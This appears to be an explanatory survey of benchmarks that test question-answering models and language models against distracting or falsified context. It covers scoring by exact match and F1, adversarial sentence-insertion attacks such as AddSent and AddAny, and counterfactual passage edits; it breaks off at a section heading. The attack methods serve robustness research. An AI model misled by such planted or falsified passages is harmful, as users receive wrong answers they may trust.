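# Testing question-answering models with distracting or false context: benchmarks, exact match and F1

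## What is being tested, and how are answers scored?

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary words, such as "Who wrote the film Gigli?", and returns an answer. Some systems answer only from what they learned in training. Many also read text that comes with the question, called the context, such as a document from the user or a few passages from a search engine.

The context given to a question-answering system can be irrelevant, false, or true of a different year or person from the one in the question. Since 2017 researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with reference answers) that deliberately give a system such context and measure how often it still answers correctly. Many of the questions come from a few older datasets. The usual scores are exact match and F1, which both compare the wording of an answer with the wording of a reference. Bulian, Buck and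 colleagues (2022) write in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* that the field "relies almost exclusively" on these two scores.

### Reading comprehension and open-domain questions

In reading comprehension, the system gets a question and a passage that contains the answer. The standard dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by showing paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles to crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The workers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers in it. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph says that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question of what causes precipitation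 to fall is "gravity".

In open-domain question answering, the system gets a question without an accompanying paragraph and usually has to search a large text collection before it can answer. Researchers studying distracting or false context most often use Natural Questions and TriviaQA for this task, though both datasets originally had a somewhat different format.

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google. For each query, an annotator looked at a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked a long answer (typically a paragraph) and, where possible, a short one (typically a name or other entity). For the query "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the short answer is "jet-black". Only 36% of the queries received a short answer or a yes-or-no answer.

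Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, turned that task into an open-domain test by removing the Wikipedia page that came with it. They kept only the questions that had short answers and dropped every answer of more than five tokens (roughly, words), because longer answers tended to look like excerpts from a page. This left 3,610 test questions, and later papers that report a score on Natural Questions often use this set.

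Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from about 95,000 questions and answers taken from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They then searched web pages and Wikipedia articles for evidence, and found about six documents per question, with an average length of 2,895 words. Their own check suggested that the documents contained the answer for about 80% of the questions with Wikipedia evidence and 75% of those with web evidence, so many questions had poor context even without deliberate changes.

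SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote their questions with the paragraph in view, and as Lee and colleagues point out, the questions share unusually many words with it. A system can therefore answer many SQuAD questions by finding the sentence that most resembles the question, but this works only when the most similar sentence is also the right one. People who type a query into Google have not seen the answer, so their wording contains fewer clues to it.

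### The retriever and the reader

Most open-domain systems have a retriever, which finds passages, and a reader, which produces an answer from them. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential early version called DrQA. Its retriever scores about five million Wikipedia articles by the words and word pairs they share with the question, giving rare ones more weight, and passes the top five to the reader. The reader is a neural network that estimates, for each word in those articles, how likely the answer is to start there and how likely it is to end there. The system returns the short span with the best combination of the two.

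The retriever limits which questions the reader can answer. For SQuAD questions, at least one of the five articles DrQA retrieved contained the answer text 77.8% of the time. In the other 22% of cases, none of them did, so these systems routinely have to process irrelevant context.

Lee and colleagues trained the two parts together, and their formula shows how a retriever's mistake can travel. For a question *q*, a passage *b* and a span *s* within that passage, the system computes

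score(*b*, *s*, *q*) = retriever score(*b*, *q*) + reader score(*b*, *s*, *q*)

and returns the span with the highest total. There were over 13 million passages, each with more than 2,000 possible spans. Since the two scores simply add up, a passage that looks very relevant can lift a mediocre span above a better one from elsewhere.

The current form of this design is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. An encoder turns the question and every document into vectors (lists of numbers), and the retriever returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. A large language model then receives the question, those documents and an instruction. The language model does the job of DrQA's reader, but it writes its answer freely instead of copying it from the text. Exact match and F1 were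 introduced when systems copied their answers from the text.

### What the model already knows

A language model can often answer questions without any context. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) showed this in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* with T5, a family of Google models. They trained T5 further on questions and answers, with no passages, so its correct answers had to come from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They called this task closed-book question answering, after exams in which students may not bring notes. The best version of T5 scored 35.2 on the open-domain form of Natural Questions, while the best system in their comparison that searched for evidence scored 41.5.

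A model can answer a question from parametric knowledge, which is stored in its parameters during training, or from contextual knowledge, which comes from the text it is given. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two give different answers.

Parametric knowledge complicates every test in this field, because a correct answer does not prove that the model read the passage. Usually only the developer can check what a model saw in training. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) avoided this problem in *NanoKnow* by using nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. They searched that text for the answers to SQuAD and Natural Questions and sorted the questions by whether the answer was there. Then they gave the models SQuAD questions with the original paragraphs, which contained the answers. One model with 1.9 billion parameters, marked by another language model, answered 74.0% correctly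 where the training text had contained the answer and 68.0% where it had not. The gap suggests that earlier exposure helps even when the answer is in the passage. Alternatively, questions about widely discussed topics may be easier to begin with.

### Distractors, false passages and true passages about something else

A distractor is text that resembles an answer to the question but neither answers it nor contradicts the gold answer (the reference answer used for scoring). TriviaQA contains natural examples. One question asks in which television series Rebecca Front plays Detective Chief Superintendent Innocent. The evidence describes all of her roles, so the names of the other series are distractors. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers from a strong system of the time and attributed 11 of them at least partly to such distractors.

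A counterfactual passage supports a false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) gives an example for the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you". The original passage includes the words "Tami Lynn (born 1942, Gert Town, New Orleans". Setiawan's program replaces "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" throughout and changes nothing else, so the passage is as fluent and relevant as before but supports the wrong answer. The program tries to replace a person with another person, or a year with another year, so that the new answer is of the right type.

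In the remaining case, the context is true but doesn't match the question. Suppose the question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, and the passage correctly gives the rate for 1 January 2016. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) call such context out-of-scope in *MisleadQA*. The context can also describe the wrong place (the right year in another state) or the wrong person (someone else with the same name).

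Wang and colleagues treat each passage as a claim with two parts, a scope and a value. The scope says which year, place or person the claim is about. This gives a compact way of telling the cases apart:

| Passage | Scope it states | Value it gives | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1 January 2015 | the 2015 rate | yes |
| Counterfactual | 1 January 2015 | the 2016 rate | no |
| Out-of-scope | 1 January 2016 | the 2016 rate | yes |

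The last two passages push the model towards the same wrong answer. It can avoid that answer in the out-of-scope case just by comparing two dates it has been given, but in the counterfactual case it needs another source of information, either its own memory or a second passage.

Distractors and out-of-scope passages can be hard to tell apart because neither contradicts the gold answer, and a passage about Rebecca Front's other roles is a borderline case. In practice, only an out-of-scope passage gives a definite value for exactly what the question asks about. With a counterfactual passage, researchers disagree about what counts as a correct answer, since a model might have instructions to answer from the passage alone.

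### Exact match and F1

Both scores are computed after normalising the system's answer and the gold answer, so that trivial differences don't affect the result. The usual procedure, described by Roberts and colleagues, lowercases the text and removes punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. For example, "The Guns of Navarone" becomes "guns of navarone".

Exact match (EM) is then 1 if the two normalised strings are identical and 0 if they are not.

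F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It treats each answer as a bag of words, which means that order does not matter but repeats do. Let *o* be the number of words the two answers have in common, *a* the number of words in the system's answer and *g* the number in the gold answer. Precision is *o*/*a*, the share of the system's words that belong in the gold answer. Recall is *o*/*g*, the share of the gold answer's words that the system produced. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either one is low:

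F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*o* / (*a* + *g*)

If the answers share no words, F1 is 0.

Take a question with the gold answer "John Elway", and a system that replies "John Elway, the Broncos quarterback". Normalisation removes the comma and "the", which leaves four words: "john elway broncos quarterback". Two of them are in the gold answer, so precision is 2/4 = 0.5 and recall is 2/2 = 1. F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. EM is 0. Some other possible replies to the same question:

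| System's answer | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Elway | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| John Elway, the Broncos quarterback | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Elway | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Dan Marino | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many questions have several gold answers. For SQuAD's development and test questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two extra answers from other crowdworkers. For TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues accepted the alternative names that Wikipedia lists for an entity. The scoring script compares the system's answer with each gold answer and keeps the best score. If the list for the Elway question also included "Broncos quarterback John Elway", the longer reply would have an F1 of 1 because it has the same four words, but its EM would still be 0 because the order differs.

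The score for a whole dataset is the mean over its questions. For example, if the answers to three questions have F1 scores of 1, 0.67 and 0, the mean F1 is 0.56. If only the first answer is an exact match, EM is 0.33. Papers usually multiply these scores by 100 and report 56 and 33.

These rules suited SQuAD well because a system that copies its answer from the paragraph uses the same source text as the person who highlighted the gold answer. Their answers rarely differ in spelling or phrasing, and mostly differ in where they start and stop. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answer against the others', people reached an EM of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8. Most of the mismatches were like "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", a pair that scores 0 on EM and 0.67 on F1.

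In a similar example from Natural Questions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues asked 25 annotators where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle. Six marked "to the lungs", four marked "the lungs" and four marked "lungs". Normalisation makes the last two identical, and each has an F1 score of 0.67 against "to the lungs". Partial credit is sensible for differences this small, and a short program can calculate it for free with the same result every time.

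Exact match and F1 work less well for language models that write their own sentences, as Roberts and colleagues had already noted. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) found that word matching rejects many of these models' correct answers. False context creates additional scoring problems. Some researchers now have a language model, called an LLM judge, score the answers.

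Papers also use the same names for different scores. Gu and colleagues report an "exact match" that only requires a gold answer to appear somewhere in the output, so "John Elway, the Broncos quarterback" would count as correct. The F1 that Kwiatkowski and colleagues report for the original Natural Questions task combines the share of the system's answers that were right with the share of answerable questions that it got right, rather than counting shared words. Neither score is directly comparable with a SQuAD-style score.

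### The robustness drop

To measure the effect of bad context, researchers ask a model the same questions twice, once with clean context and once with altered context. The robustness drop is the clean score minus the altered score, expressed in points or as a percentage of the clean score.

Setiawan tested three small language models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. EM on the questions the models answered fell from 56.9 with five good passages to 54.9 with three good passages and two distractors, a relative drop of 3.5%. The test was mild because the good passages were often copies of one another and so repeated the right answer.

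Gu and colleagues made things harder for the 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model. They started from a single passage with the answer in it and added distractors between that passage and the question. Each distractor came from a high-ranking search result that did not contain the answer. They also tried one distractor with no answer passage at all, for which the natural clean score is the closed-book one. The results on Natural Questions, as an LLM judge marked them, were:

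| Clean context | Altered context | Clean score | Altered score | Drop in points | Drop in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer passage | Answer passage and 1 distractor | 49.2 | 44.7 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Answer passage | Answer passage and 4 distractors | 49.2 | 37.8 | 11.4 | 23 |
| None | 1 distractor | 22.6 | 19.4 | 3.2 | 14 |

The top and bottom rows show why it helps to have both figures. A distractor lowered the score by more points when it appeared next to the answer passage (4.5 against 3.2), but by a larger percentage when it appeared alone (14% against 9%), because the model answered fewer questions correctly to begin with. A paper that reports only one of these figures can make the same model look more or less robust.

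The drop is also a net figure, so it can hide how many correct answers the passage spoiled. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without context and 50 with a misleading passage. The 10-point drop could mean that ten correct answers turned wrong and nothing else changed, or that eighteen turned wrong while eight wrong answers turned right. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), a study of factual questions about public companies, avoids this problem by reporting a "Misleading Rate", which is the share of questions answered correctly without context that the model gets wrong when given a misleading passage. In the example, that rate would be 17% (10 of 60) in the first case and 30% (18 of 60) in the second.

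## Can one added sentence fool a system when the answer has not changed?

Adding one sentence to each paragraph more than halved the average score of sixteen published reading-comprehension systems, even though the paragraphs still contained the right answers and the new sentences did not contradict them. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) reported this result on SQuAD, and much of the later work on distracting context builds on its method. The systems were far weaker than today's language models, so a current model should not be expected to do as badly.

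For one of the paragraphs, the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF, a system that picks a span from the paragraph much as DrQA's reader does, then changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean". Its EM and F1 on this question fell from 1 to 0.

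### Adversarial accuracy

Jia and Liang call a procedure that alters test examples an adversary. It takes a paragraph *p*, a question *q* and a gold answer *a*, and returns an altered version of the three. It may also run the system *f* to find out which alterations hurt it most. The system's adversarial accuracy is its mean score on the altered examples:

Adv(*f*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *v*(*A*(*p*, *q*, *a*, *f*), *f*)

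Here *N* is the number of examples, *A* is the adversary, and *v* is the F1 score of the system's answer. If *A* changes nothing, this is the ordinary mean F1.

The measure only makes sense under two conditions. The altered example must be valid, meaning a human would still judge the gold answer correct. Otherwise a lower score might only show that the answer key is now wrong. The altered example must also stay close to the original, or the test becomes a different and harder one. Jia and Liang don't define closeness precisely, but they leave the question, the answer and the original paragraph unchanged and add one sentence at the end. They avoid the beginning because readers expect a topic sentence there, and the middle because a new sentence could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

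With this design, an example is valid as long as the added sentence doesn't contradict the gold answer. A true passage about the wrong year or person can meet this condition, but a counterfactual passage can't, because it is written to contradict the answer.

### How AddSent and AddAny build the added text

The main adversary, AddSent, has four steps. Jia and Liang illustrate them with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

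1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program can't change any word, it gives up and returns the original example.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. There are 26 types, each with one fixed fake answer. Every person becomes "Jeff Dean", for example, and the fake answer for the ABC question is "Central Park".
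3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, since the rules often produce bad English. Three more remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the gold answer. AddSent then tries every remaining version on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

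The first step does the most to keep the example valid, because a statement about NBC's foreign distribution does not answer a question about who handles ABC's domestic distribution. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the sentences that had fooled one version of BiDAF. Only one could be read as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Another seven had small grammatical errors.

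AddOneSent is a simpler variant that picks one of the approved sentences at random. It never uses the system's answers to choose, so every system gets the same sentence.

AddAny searches for ten words, grammatical or not, that confuse a particular system. It starts with ten random common words. At each position in turn, it tries 20 random common words and every word from the question, and keeps the one that lowers the system's expected F1 the most. Expected F1 is the average F1 of all the answers the system might give, weighted by the probability the system assigns to each. The search needs these probabilities because changing one word often leaves the top answer the same, so the F1 of that answer alone wouldn't show whether the change had helped. The result is gibberish full of question words. A variant called AddCommon tries only the random common words.

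### How the systems of 2017 did

The tests used 1,000 random questions from SQuAD's development set. Jia and Liang designed their adversaries with four systems at hand, two versions each of BiDAF and a similar network called Match-LSTM, and then tried AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve others. The mean F1 scores were:

| Added text | Four systems | All sixteen systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.4 |
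| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not tested |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested |

(The AddOneSent means follow from the scores that Jia and Liang list for each system.)

A high score on the original questions did not prevent a large drop under AddSent. The system with the best score on those questions fell from 81.1 to 39.4, and the most robust system, Mnemonic Reader, fell from 78.5 to 46.6.

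The added sentence caused the errors. Jia and Liang looked at questions that the four main systems had answered exactly right before AddSent and wrong afterwards. In 96.6% of these cases, the systems took their wrong answer from the added sentence.

The systems seem to have been matching words. Of the questions that one version of BiDAF still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those that the added sentence caused it to get wrong. It was also fooled less often on short questions. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, and in a short question this leaves few others for the distractor to share. AddSent therefore exploits the same strategy that makes SQuAD easy, which is to look for the sentence that most resembles the question.

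### The worst of five sentences

AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five sentences, which lowers human scores too. Jia and Liang showed each example to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. Human F1 fell from 92.6 on the original paragraphs to 79.5 under AddSent, a drop of 13.1 points, but only to 89.2 under AddOneSent, a drop of 3.4 points.

People make occasional mistakes whatever the paragraph says, and AddSent gives them up to five chances to make one. Suppose a careful reader has a 5% chance of a slip on any question, and the added sentences have no effect at all. The chance of at least one slip in five independent attempts is

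1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

If only the worst of five attempts counts, an error rate of 5% becomes 23%. Sometimes fewer than five sentences passed the checks, so the real inflation was smaller, but the human errors fit this explanation, since only 27.3% of people's new wrong answers came from the added sentence.

For the sixteen systems, the choice of sentence accounts for about 10 of the 39 points lost (46.6 under AddOneSent against 36.4 under AddSent), but I would not dismiss that difference as noise.

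If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, and one wording fools it while another doesn't, the wording made the difference. The worst case is the right measure if someone can try several sentences and use the most harmful one. A randomly chosen sentence is a more realistic test for text that a system comes across by accident.

The same gap appears with language models. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), a study of how irrelevant sentences disturb a model's internal processing, compares four ways of choosing the added sentence: the most damaging one for each question, one of median harm, a random one, or the same one for every question. The measured damage is larger when the selection is harsher.

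Language models, like people, can answer the same question differently each time, because they usually choose their words with some randomness. If a model gets a question right half of the time, its accuracy on two batches of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance alone. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) correct for this by drawing both batches from answers given without any added text, measuring the apparent effect, and subtracting it from the effect they see with added text.

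How the added sentences are chosen also affects whether a test can be reused on another system. BiDAF scored 45.7 with randomly chosen sentences, 40.3 with sentences chosen to fool Match-LSTM, and 34.3 with sentences chosen to fool BiDAF itself. A sentence that fools one system is therefore somewhat more likely than a random one to fool another. AddAny's gibberish transferred much less well. BiDAF scored 4.8 on the strings tuned to it and 57.1 on those tuned to Match-LSTM.

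### Training against a known attack

One remedy is to put distractors in the training data. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on SQuAD plus sentences generated by the first three steps of AddSent, leaving out the crowdworkers to save money. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on the original questions fell slightly, from 75.8 to 75.1.

They then made two superficial changes to the attack. The new version, AddSentMod, used different fake answers (for example, "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean") and put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph. The retrained system scored 39.2, hardly better than its 34.3 without the extra training. Apparently it had learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid a few familiar names.

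Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the two changes using a stronger system. They also built more varied training data, AddSentDiverse, in which the distractor appears at a random position and its fake answer is a random SQuAD answer of the right type. The F1 scores were:

| Training data | AddSent | AddSent, sentence at the start | AddSentMod |
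|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 42.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 79.6 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 77.0 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

Moving the sentence lowered the AddSent-trained system's score by almost 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5, so the system had relied mainly on the sentence's position. Training on varied distractors removed both weaknesses. But all of these distractors follow the AddSent method, so a score of 77 doesn't measure how well the system would handle one that a person wrote from scratch.

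The same question applies to a recent result from Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026). In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, they trained the 110-million-parameter model ELECTRA-base on a mixture of SQuAD and AddSent examples. Its EM on AddSent rose from 68.9 to 88.4, within two points of its score on ordinary SQuAD questions. They did not report a test with the sentence moved or the fake answers changed. One of their training mixtures also contained 10,570 ordinary SQuAD questions, exactly the size of the development set they used for testing. If these were the same questions, the model had already seen the answers, which would explain why its EM on ordinary questions rose from 85.5 to 90.0.

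A fixed set of attacks is most informative about systems that have never trained on it. AddSent has been public since 2017, so it could well be in the training data of a language model built from large amounts of web text. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing new distractors or by using text that changes naturally, such as revised Wikipedia articles.

### Overstability and oversensitivity

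Adversarial examples came from image recognition, where researchers change an image so slightly that a person can't see the difference, but the system gives it a different label. Jia and Liang call this weakness oversensitivity because the system reacts to a change that doesn't matter.

AddSent exposes the opposite weakness, overstability, in which a system fails to react to a change that matters. For example, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" share most of their words but describe different events. An overstable system treats both as good matches for a question about Tesla. The term can be confusing because the system's answer does change under AddSent. It refers to the system still treating a sentence as a match after the name and date have changed.

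Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, tested for this more directly by changing the question instead of the paragraph. They trained BERT, a 2018 Google language model, on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. One paragraph describes how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to. It gave the same answer, with 99% probability, when asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to after the Spanish attack.

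Welbl and colleagues' program searched for such questions by swapping names for other names of the same kind. It counted a success only if the model gave its old answer with a higher probability than before. With the largest search budget, it succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer. Swapping other words, such as one verb for another, worked on up to 95%, but that figure is inflated because many of the new questions made no sense or still had the same answer. In a sample of successful attacks that the researchers inspected, 84% of the name swaps were valid, compared with 51% of the word swaps.

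They then trained BERT to call such altered questions unanswerable. The success rate of the name swaps fell from 54.7% to 18.9%, and the model's F1 on AddSent rose from 66.0 to 70.3. The F1 gain is modest, but it is better evidence of robustness than most retraining results because the training included no AddSent sentences. It also suggests that the two tests detect the same underlying weakness.

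However, training a model on unanswerable questions may make it less robust to added sentences. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, added AddOneSent-style sentences to answerable questions and compared models trained with and without unanswerable questions. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, fell from 91.5 to 70.5 F1 when trained without unanswerable questions and from 84.8 to 58.0 when trained with them.

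RoBERTa switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of the questions without the extra training and on 8.0% with it. But the model with the extra training also switched from a right answer to "unanswerable" on another 20.5%. Both kinds of error get an F1 of 0. When the researchers removed the option to abstain, the model with the extra training scored 75.1 under attack, compared with 70.5 for the other. So the extra training had made the model better at recognising the distractor, but it often abstained instead of giving the right answer.

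### How newer models do

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) evaluated over 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard. Systems with higher SQuAD scores generally did better on AddSent too, but the relationship was looser than it was for newly collected questions without distractors.

Recent scores on the original attack sets come mostly from older kinds of model. *Look Within or Look Beyond* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large version of RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD, scores 92.4 F1 on the original questions, 77.7 on AddSent and 90.7 on AddAny. AddSent still lowers its score by about 15 points, compared with 39 for the average system of 2017. AddAny, once by far the strongest attack, lowers it by less than two, probably because its word strings were tuned to other systems and such strings had transferred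 badly from the start.

For large language models, the closest equivalents are new distractors written for other datasets. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports testing GPT-4 on 250 questions that require several facts. The added paragraphs contained a plausible chain of facts leading to a different answer. Adding two paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 from 87.1 to 79.9, and adding four lowered it from 91.1 to 77.0.

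Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They added either a random document or a distractor that a language model had written for the specific question. These are some of the scores on MuSiQue, another dataset whose questions require several facts:

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Written distractor |
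|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

Gemini's 50-point drop is larger than the average drop under AddSent in 2017. On SealQA, a set of questions for models that search the web, the same kind of distractor lowered its score by less than two points. Results this uneven make it unclear whether all the distractors were valid. The researchers describe filtering out distractors that might help a model find the answer. Jia and Liang's crowdworkers instead removed sentences that contradicted the answer. A distractor that contradicts the answer would make the model look worse than it is.

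The results do agree with the earlier finding about shared words. Lee and colleagues grouped the distractors by similarity to the question and found that as similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a very small test. With fifty distractors in the context, accuracy was 100% when none of them closely resembled the sentence with the answer, 67% when one did and 33% when two did. These copies differed from the true sentence only in a number. If that number was the answer, the copies contradicted the true answer and were not harmless distractors.

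Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by putting about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question. The method resembles AddAny without the search, and the added text can't contradict anything. For each question, they calculated Δ, the change in the share of correct answers. They report the mean of Δ, which is the usual robustness drop with its sign reversed, and the mean loss among the tenth of questions with the largest losses, after subtracting the part expected from chance.

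On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 0.9 points overall but by 11.0 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by 1.8 points overall and by 51.6 points on its own worst-affected tenth. The averages barely changed because accuracy improved on other questions. The affected questions also differed between models. The average correlation between any two models' changes was 0.00, so a list of the questions that mislead one model would be of little use for testing another.

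## When a passage is edited to be false, do models follow it or their memory?

The answer depends on the model and on how the passage reads. Small question-answering models of 2021 often ignored an edited passage and repeated an answer they had learned in training. Large language models more often follow a coherent false passage, even when they can answer the question correctly without it. Part of this change comes from the tests, as researchers went from swapping single names to having language models write whole false passages.

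Since researchers disagree about whether following a false passage is an error, the studies below differ in which behaviour they treat as the failure.

### Replacing the answer throughout a passage

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method that Setiawan later used to turn "Tami Lynn" into "Anne Archer". One of its questions is who the US fought in World War 1, and the passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When a program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage, the model still answers "Germany".

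The program first looks for questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and drops the rest. It then replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with a substitute, which becomes the new gold answer. There are four ways to choose the substitute. The examples below are for the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?":

| Substitution | Where the new answer comes from | Example | Fluent | Correct |
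|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Corpus | An answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | An entity of the same type with a chosen level of Wikipedia traffic | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type from the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not measured |

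The last two columns come from a human check of 80 to 100 passages of each kind. "Fluent" is the share of passages where the new answer fitted grammatically. "Correct" is the share where a person who read the question and passage highlighted the expected answer. Corpus substitution, the main test, scored 9 points below the original passages on correctness. So when a model fails to give the substitute answer, the edited passage is sometimes the cause.

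Alias substitution is a control because both names are correct, so there is no conflict. Type swaps are deliberately absurd and test whether a model rejects an impossible answer.

### The memorization ratio

Longpre and colleagues keep only the questions that a model answers correctly (by exact match) with the original passage. They then sort its answers to the edited passages into three groups: the original answer, the substitute, and anything else. If *p*ₒ is the share of original answers and *p*ₛ the share of substitutes, the memorization ratio is

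*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Among the questions where the model gave one of the two answers, a ratio of 1 means it always gave the original, and 0 means it always gave the substitute. Papers often report the ratio as a percentage.

The ratio leaves out all other answers. Suppose a model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 questions, the substitute to 50, and something else to 30. Its ratio is 20/70, or 0.29. A model that gives 2 original answers, 5 substitutes and 93 other answers has the same ratio, although only 7 of its 100 answers came from the passage or its memory.

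Longpre and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa that can only copy its answer from the passage. Its ratio was close to zero, since the original answer was no longer there to copy. But on at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly before the edit, it picked some other span instead of the substituted answer. On questions about news articles, the figure was 27%.

They also read 40 of the "other" answers that the language model T5 gave after corpus substitution. Nearly half (47.5%) were made up and did not appear in the passage. For example, given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Another 20% were the original answer or the substitute in different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", which exact match counts as wrong.

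Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, raise two further objections to the ratio. It gives a single number for a whole model, although a model may be easier to sway on some subjects than on others. It also covers only passages that contradict the model's memory, not those that agree with it or are unrelated to it.

Their alternative starts from the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. The persuasion score of a context *c* for a question *q* is

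ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) × log [*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)]

where the sum runs over all answers *a*. Here *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) is the probability of the answer after the model has read *c*, and *p*(*a* | *q*) is the average of that probability over all contexts. The susceptibility score of the question is its average persuasion score:

χ(*q*) = Σ *p*(*c*) × ψ(*c*, *q*)

Suppose a model reads one of two equally likely passages, one naming Germany and the other Taiwan. If it always answers with the country in the passage, each answer has an average probability of 0.5. Each passage then has a persuasion score of log(1/0.5), or 0.69, so the susceptibility score is also 0.69. If the model answers "Germany" whatever it reads, the susceptibility score is 0.

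Unlike the ratio, susceptibility takes every answer into account. However, it measures only how much the answer changes, not whether the change follows the passage. A model that responded to the Taiwan passage with "France" would also score 0.69.

Du and colleagues computed both measures for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Entities with a high memorization ratio had low susceptibility, but those with a low ratio could have high or low susceptibility. One reason is that the probabilities can shift a lot or a little when an answer changes, depending on how confident the model was at first. The researchers also found, in one model, that entities which appeared often in the training data were less susceptible. Computing susceptibility requires access to a model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. The studies below use the memorization ratio or plain shares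 of answers.

### Why T5 often repeated its training answers

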